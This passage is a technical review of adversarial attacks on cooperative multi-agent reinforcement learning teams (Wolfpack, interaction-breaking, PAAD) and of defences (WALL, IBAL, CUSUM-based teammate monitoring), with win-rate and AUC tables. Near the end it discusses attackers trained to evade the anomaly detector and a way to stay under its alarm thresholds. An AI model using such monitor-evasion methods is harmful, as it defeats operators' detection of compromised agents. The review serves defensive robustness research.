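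PAAD requires the actor's weights, which a developer training a defence already has. The paper puts this attacker into ATLA's alternating training and compares the result with ordinary ATLA on single robots trained with PPO. Each version did better against the kind of attacker it had trained with, but ATLA's lead against its own attacker was much smaller than the PAAD version's lead against PAAD. The paper reports that the PAAD version trains robust agents faster when computing time is limited.

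### Wolfpack and WALL

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that targets one agent and then the teammates that respond to help. The attacker first picks a random agent and replaces its action with the one that gives the lowest joint value $Q_{tot}$. The attacker then calculates how a learning update in response to that loss would change each teammate's Q-values, converts the old and new values into probabilities, and selects the m teammates whose probabilities change most, as measured by KL divergence. For the next three steps, the attacker replaces their actions in the same way.

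To choose when to attack, the attacker trains a transformer, a type of network suited to sequences, to predict future states. The attacker uses these predictions to estimate how much $Q_{tot}$ would fall if the attack began at each of the next 20 possible starting steps, and is more likely to start where the fall is largest.

The matching defence, WALL, trains the team while this attack is running. The victims were QMIX, VDN and QPLEX teams, all value-based with discrete actions. On six StarCraft maps, QMIX teams won the following percentages of games:

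| Training | No attack | Random actions | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

EGA is an earlier attack that combines several attackers, each targeting one agent at a time. The ROMANCE defence trains against EGA, but WALL withstood EGA better than ROMANCE did, even though WALL had not trained on it. WALL's performance in ordinary play did not drop.

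Some of Wolfpack's extra damage may come from changing more actions. With three follow-up victims, one Wolfpack attack replaces 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 actions in four steps, while attacking one agent for the same four steps replaces four. But choosing the follow-up victims and the timing at random did less damage, so the targeting matters too.

### Interaction-breaking training

WALL does not withstand an attack that the same research group published in 2026. The attack, described by Lee, Kang and colleagues in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, splits the team into two random groups at the start of each training episode and disrupts cooperation between them.

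The attacker estimates the mutual information between each number an agent observes and the other group's actions. It then sets the most informative numbers to zero, so that the groups can hardly see each other. If one marine is cut off from seven others, it loses 35 of the 80 numbers it observes. The attacker also replaces some of the smaller group's actions with those least related to what the other group is doing. In StarCraft, these replacement actions are often retreats.

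The defence, IBAL, trains a team under this attack and makes the action changes more frequent once the team succeeds at least 80% of the time. The attack doesn't use a value function, so IBAL can also train MAPPO teams. But the part of the attack that changes actions compares every available action, so it would need changes to work with DDPG's continuous actions.

Lee and colleagues also tested the trained teams with one randomly chosen unit disabled. In the eight-against-eight marine battle, ordinary QMIX won 13% of these games, WALL 25% and IBAL 87%. Seven working marines can evidently beat eight most of the time, so the ordinary QMIX team lost mostly because it failed to reorganise, rather than because it was a marine short. Lee and colleagues chose some of IBAL's settings using this test, which probably inflated its result, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

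### Does training against one attack help with others?

Lee and colleagues tested QMIX teams with different defences against the same attacks. Averaged over six StarCraft maps, the teams won these percentages of games:

| Training | No attack | Random | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary QMIX | 97 | 72 | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 |
| Random observation noise | 97 | 80 | 87 | 73 | 55 | 5 |
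| Random action changes | 97 | 78 | 79 | 81 | 60 | 5 |
| FGSM | 97 | 84 | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 |
| ATLA | 97 | 81 | 91 | 68 | 63 | 11 |
| ROMANCE | 98 | 83 | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 |
| WALL | 98 | 85 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 |
| IBAL | 99 | 89 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 |

There is good evidence that adversarial training gives some robustness to attacks not used in training. WALL changes only actions during training, yet it raised the win rate under FGSM, which falsifies observations, from 74% to 89%. Training with ATLA, which changes only observations, raised the win rate under Wolfpack, which changes actions, from 40% to 63%. IBAL reached 86% against Wolfpack without training on it.

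But much of this benefit doesn't require a clever attacker. Training with random action changes raised the win rate under Wolfpack to 60%, almost as high as ATLA or ROMANCE. It also protected against EGA much better than ATLA did. Teams may gain mainly from experiencing situations where something has gone wrong.

The last column supports the opposite view, that adversarial training mostly prepares a team for the attacks it was trained against. WALL won 92% of games under its own attack but 14% under interaction-breaking, where no other earlier defence did better. In the eight-marine battle, WALL's win rates under the same two attacks were 85.5% and 13.5%.

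The interaction-breaking attack is also much more severe than FGSM, which changes each number in one agent's observation by 0.1. On the maps with the three smallest teams, the interaction-breaking attack's settings imply that the attacker replaces the chosen agent's action at every step. This can't fully explain WALL's failure, because WALL also won less than 20% of games on the other three maps, where the attacker replaces actions in only about a quarter of steps. But the attacker hides a lot of information on those maps too, so the results don't show whether WALL fails because the attack is a new type or because it is stronger.

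Adversarial training appears to give protection that extends to similar disturbances, but a good score against several known attacks doesn't show that a team is safe from new ones. WALL looked broadly robust in 2025, and the hardened versions of KataGo also lost to newly trained adversaries. Lee and colleagues used new random seeds for their test attacks, but they don't report training a new attacker specifically to beat the finished IBAL team.

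#### Costs and results for MAPPO

Without an attack, none of the defences lowered the average win rate, but ordinary QMIX already won 97% of games on these maps, so small harms or benefits might not show up. On a harder version of StarCraft with random units and starting positions, IBAL's win rate without an attack was 6 to 23 percentage points higher than ordinary QMIX's, although results varied a lot between training runs.

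The clearer drawback is longer training. Ordinary QMIX took about 47 hours on average to train, IBAL 56, WALL 100 and ATLA 106. ATLA takes longer because it has to train a second learner, and WALL because it has to train and run its transformer.

Lee and colleagues also trained MAPPO teams on three maps. Under the interaction-breaking attack, ordinary MAPPO won 7% of games on average, MAPPO with ATLA 15% and MAPPO with IBAL 96%. The only other attack in this test was random, so the test doesn't show whether IBAL protects MAPPO against a strong attack not used in training. They did not test DDPG or MADDPG.

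### Detecting abnormal actions

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave the team's policies unchanged and have each agent monitor its teammates. Predator 1, for example, uses a recurrent network to predict predator 2's next action from its own observations. The prediction is a Gaussian distribution with mean $\hat a_t$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$. After seeing the real action $a_t$, predator 1 computes a normality score:

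$$z_t=-\tfrac12(a_t-\hat a_t)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-\hat a_t).$$

The score is zero when the action equals the predicted mean and falls as the action moves away from it. If the Gaussian model is correct and the action has d components, the score has mean −d/2 and variance d/2. These values stay the same throughout the game, even though the predictions change.

One strange action proves little, so the detector accumulates evidence with a method called CUSUM:

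$$C_t=\max\left(0,\ C_{t-1}+\frac{-d/2-z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}}-w\right).$$

The detector raises an alarm when its counter C passes a threshold. For example, with w = 0.75, an action with two uncorrelated components, both two standard deviations from the prediction, has a score of −4 and raises C by 2.25. With a threshold of 6, three such actions in a row trigger an alarm. During normal play, C tends to fall back to zero. A second counter detects scores that stay unusually high, which would mean the agent has become too predictable.

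Modelling the action components together is important. In the particle chase, the detector did little better than guessing against random actions when it treated the components as independent instead of using a full covariance matrix. The Gaussian model also suits continuous control better than a detector that divides actions into discrete settings. With three settings for each of the five action components in this version of the chase, the discrete detector needs 3⁵ = 243 outputs, while the Gaussian model needs 20.

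#### How well it detects attacks

A low threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. For every threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of attacked episodes the detector flags against the share of normal episodes it flags. The area under this curve, AUC-ROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a random attacked episode gets a higher suspicion score than a random normal one.

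Kazari and colleagues tested PPO teams in Multiwalker, where robots carry a package, and Pistonball, where pistons move a ball. The particle tasks, the chase and World Communication, used a distributed version of DDPG. In each case, the attacker controlled one agent's actions. The table gives the AUC, followed by the attack's damage as a percentage of the damage from the learned attack:

| Attack | Multiwalker, PPO | Pistonball, PPO | Chase, DDPG | World Communication, DDPG |
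|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned | 0.996 / 100 | 0.999 / 100 | 0.993 / 100 | 0.995 / 100 |
| Random actions | 0.995 / 66 | 0.997 / 18 | 0.843 / 91 | 0.677 / 66 |
| Gradient | 0.674 / 32 | 0.581 / 9 | 0.653 / 31 | 0.884 / 27 |
| Learned, some weight on hiding | 0.929 / 89 | 0.907 / 91 | 0.988 / 99 | 0.992 / 90 |
| Learned, more weight on hiding | 0.954 / 81 | 0.876 / 61 | 0.968 / 88 | 0.912 / 69 |

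The detector achieved an AUC above 0.99 against the most damaging attack in every task, and usually caught it within five steps. It was trained only on normal play, with no examples of any of these attacks. It does not affect ordinary performance unless an operator acts on a false alarm.

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. The random attack on DDPG teams doesn't fit this conclusion well. In the chase, it did 91% as much damage as the learned attack but was detected with an AUC of only 0.843. In World Communication, it lowered the reward from 37.6 to 30.4 and was detected with an AUC of 0.677.

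A detector with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose its threshold is set so that it catches 95% of attacks and raises an alarm in 5% of normal episodes. If only one episode in 1,000 is under attack, about 98% of the alarms will be false.

#### An attacker who knows about the detector

The two hiding attacks in the table were trained with access to the detector's scores. Their reward combined harm to the team with a penalty for moving the scores away from their normal average. In Pistonball, putting more weight on this penalty lowered the detector's AUC to 0.876 while keeping 61% of the damage. A better-trained attacker might find a better trade-off between damage and hiding, so these AUCs are an optimistic estimate of the detector's performance against an informed opponent.

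Under this formula, an action that is exactly one standard deviation from the prediction in each of d uncorrelated components scores −d/2, which is the normal average. An attacker could therefore push every action that far in a harmful direction without raising either counter. A normal agent's deviations tend to cancel out over time, but the attacker's would all point the same way, so a detector that also tracked the direction of the errors could catch this. The attack could do little harm if the teammates could predict the agent's actions closely.

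Kazari and colleagues support the Gaussian model by showing that average scores in normal play are close to the theoretical value (in the chase, −2.49 against −2.5). This is weak evidence, because fitting the covariance by maximum likelihood pushes the average towards −d/2 even if the true distribution isn't Gaussian.

Detecting an attack also doesn't settle how the team should respond. If the operator shuts down predator 2 after an alarm, the other two have to hunt without it. Kazari and colleagues did not test how the team performs after an alarm. The ordinary StarCraft teams that lost a unit often failed to adapt, so a detector may work best with a team that has also trained with a member missing.
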